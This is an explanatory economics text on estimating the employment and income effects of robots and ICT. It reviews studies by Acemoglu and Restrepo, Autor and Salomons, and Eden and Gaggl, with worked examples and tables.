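Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots is the clearest attempt to turn a local estimate into a national one. They estimated how much robots reduced employment and pay in a zone relative to other zones, then used a model in which zones trade with one another to work out the national effect.

Each zone in the model produces goods it can sell anywhere and services it sells only locally. When a factory in Detroit installs robots, its goods become cheaper for buyers in every zone. Income from capital and profits also goes to households across the country. These benefits raise the demand for labour even in zones without robots.

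The calculation has three steps. The economists first took most of the model's parameters from other evidence, including:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost saving when a robot takes over a task | 30% |
| Workers whose output one robot matches in an automated task | 3 |
| Share of household spending on goods that zones trade | 25% |
| Elasticity of substitution between versions of a product from different zones | 5 |
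| Elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries | 1 |

They then chose the two remaining parameters so that the model reproduced their local estimates. One is how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay, and the other is how quickly robots become more expensive as a zone installs more of them. Finally, they used the model to calculate what happens when robot use rises throughout the country.

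| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In one zone, relative to others | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Hourly pay | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |

The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. Scaling up the local estimate gives a loss of 756,000 jobs, but the model gives a loss of about 400,000. In the equation $a + b \times \text{exposure}$, the slope is −0.39, average exposure is 1 and the national effect is −0.20, so the constant must be about +0.19. The model therefore implies that a zone without robots gained roughly 0.2 points of employment because other zones used them, and that such gains offset about half of the local loss.

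The model also predicts that robot use would rise by 136 per cent, close to the actual increase of 139 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring because the economists did not choose the parameters to match that figure. They report that reasonable changes to the main assumptions make little difference to the result.

However, changing the numbers does not test the model's structure. The model assumes that goods move between zones at no cost, so Detroit's cheaper cars benefit neighbouring zones no more than distant ones. The evidence on Chinese imports suggests that real links between zones are much less even. If the loss of factory wages in Detroit also hurt nearby zones, the local estimate of −0.39, which the model starts from, would be inaccurate.

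Another weak point is that the model matches the local estimates only if the supply of labour changes by about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent change in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo defend this figure as consistent with short-run movements in national pay and employment. But their estimates cover more than a decade, and people may respond differently to a lasting fall in pay than to a temporary one.

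They advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones. When they repeated the calculation using data up to 2014, one more robot per thousand workers reduced national employment by 0.15 percentage points and pay by 0.67 per cent. The employment loss is smaller than in the first calculation, and the pay loss is larger. Huang's similar calculation for AI gave a national gain or loss, depending on how much money AI saves.

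This calculation cannot simply be repeated for ICT, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found no detectable relationship between IT capital and local employment, so the model would have no clear local loss to match. The estimates based on routine work are too imprecise to use instead. The robot result shows that local losses can be partly offset elsewhere, but for office software the offset could be a larger or smaller share of the loss.

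### Can a national average hide local losses?

A national employment rate is the average of local rates, weighted by population, so a loss concentrated in a few areas still lowers it, but by a smaller amount than it lowers the rates in those areas. Suppose ICT reduces the employment rate by two percentage points in areas with a tenth of the population and has no effect anywhere else. The national rate falls by 0.2 points. It would stay the same only if employment rose enough elsewhere to offset the loss.

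Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 400,000 jobs. An effect of this size is too small to identify in national employment figures, because a single recession can move the rate by several points. Small effects are easier to detect in regional data, because researchers can compare hundreds of areas in the same year. An effect that is visible only in regional data may therefore still be national.

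Changes in the kinds of work people do are much larger, and some, such as the decline of office work since 1980, are clear in national data. But national data alone cannot show how much of these changes computers caused.

### Job losses in one industry and gains in another

Comparing industries instead of places is another way to see how job losses and gains might balance. Suppose better machines let steelmakers produce the same output with 1,000 fewer workers. Steel becomes cheaper, so carmakers expand and hire 600 people. Higher incomes create another 500 jobs in restaurants and shops. A study of steelmaking alone would find a loss of 1,000 jobs, although total employment rose by 100.

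Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share-Displacing*, estimated these separate effects using four decades of industry data from several countries. They measured automation by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour, capital and other inputs. To focus on technology rather than local booms, they used productivity changes that were common to the same industry across countries.

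Automation reduced employment in the industries where it occurred, but job gains in the industries that bought their products, along with higher overall demand, reversed those losses. Labour's share of income also fell in the automating industries, and other industries did not offset this. Total employment could therefore hold steady while workers received a smaller share of what the economy produced.

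This is the most direct evidence that job losses in one part of an economy can be offset in another. It is less informative about ICT, because productivity can also rise through better management or machines without computers. Autor and Salomons also compare industries rather than places. A steel town can lose jobs permanently even when national employment recovers, if the industries that buy its steel are in other cities.

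The offset depends on lower costs leading to higher output, and evidence from American manufacturing industries that use a lot of IT does not fit this well. *Return of the Solow Paradox* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared these industries with the rest of manufacturing. Their output shrank relative to the other industries, and their employment fell even faster. If computers had made them much more efficient, they should have cut prices and sold more.

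Productivity, or output per worker, can rise while an industry shrinks. If output falls by 5 per cent and employment by 10 per cent, output per worker rises by 5.6 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues found only limited signs of faster productivity growth in IT-intensive industries, and none after the late 1990s. The faster growth they did find came from output falling and employment falling even more. Their paper's title refers to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

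The result casts doubt on the idea that IT raised factory output enough to create new jobs, but it does not show that IT destroyed the old ones. An industry can lose customers for other reasons and then cut its workforce. The comparison is also relative, like the comparison between places, so it does not measure the total effect on manufacturing or the country. By contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries that adopted robots had lower employment but higher output, measured by value added, which fits the usual account of automation better.

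### ICT and national income

Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, avoided the missing intercept by using national totals. They asked how much of American income went to owners of ICT equipment and software, and how much to workers in routine and nonroutine occupations.

National accounts do not report the income that a firm earns from its own computers. Eden and Gaggl therefore calculated the rent that an owner would need to charge to earn the same return as on other investments:

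$$R_t = (1 + r_t)P_t - (1 - \delta_t)P_{t+1}$$

Here $P_t$ is the price of the equipment, $r_t$ is the rate of return and $\delta_t$ is the fraction that wears out in a year. Suppose a computer costs \$1,000, the rate of return is 5 per cent, a fifth of the machine's value wears out and new computers become 10 per cent cheaper. After a year, the computer is worth $0.8 \times \$900 = \$720$. To earn 5 per cent, the owner needs \$1,050 from the rent and the computer's remaining value together, so the rent must be \$330. Multiplying these rents by the amount of equipment in the country and dividing by national output gives the share of income that goes to ICT capital.

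| Share of national income | 1967 | 2013 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine workers | 37.3% | 20.7% | −16.6 |
| Nonroutine workers | 25.8% | 36.4% | +10.6 |
| ICT capital | 1.2% | 4.1% | +2.9 |
| Other capital | 35.8% | 38.9% | +3.1 |

Labour's total share fell by 6.0 points, and ICT capital's share rose by about half that amount. The rest went to other capital, whose growth in share since 2001 has come entirely from housing and other buildings. In Eden and Gaggl's model of the economy, automation through ICT also accounts for about half of the fall in labour's share.

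The much larger change was within labour income. Routine workers lost 16.6 points, of which 10.6 went to nonroutine workers. These figures combine changes in employment and pay, so they do not show how many jobs disappeared. They are also based on a broader definition of routine work than Autor and Dorn's. It includes construction, repair and transport workers, although computers could do little of their work for most of the period. The routine label is therefore not enough reason to attribute the whole decline to ICT.

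Eden and Gaggl tested whether growth in ICT could explain the whole decline. In their model, it could do so only if firms could replace routine workers with nonroutine workers far more easily than seems realistic. They concluded that automation is unlikely to be the only cause and suggested that offshoring and trade may also have contributed.

The model implies that ICT was responsible for about a third of output growth in recent decades and raised welfare by about 4 per cent. The welfare figure treats the country as a single household, so it offsets a clerk's loss against a shareholder's gain. It also depends on how easily computers can replace workers in the model, which can't be inferred from the income shares alone. In related work, Eden and Gaggl attribute more than a quarter of the worldwide fall in labour's share of income to automation through ICT.
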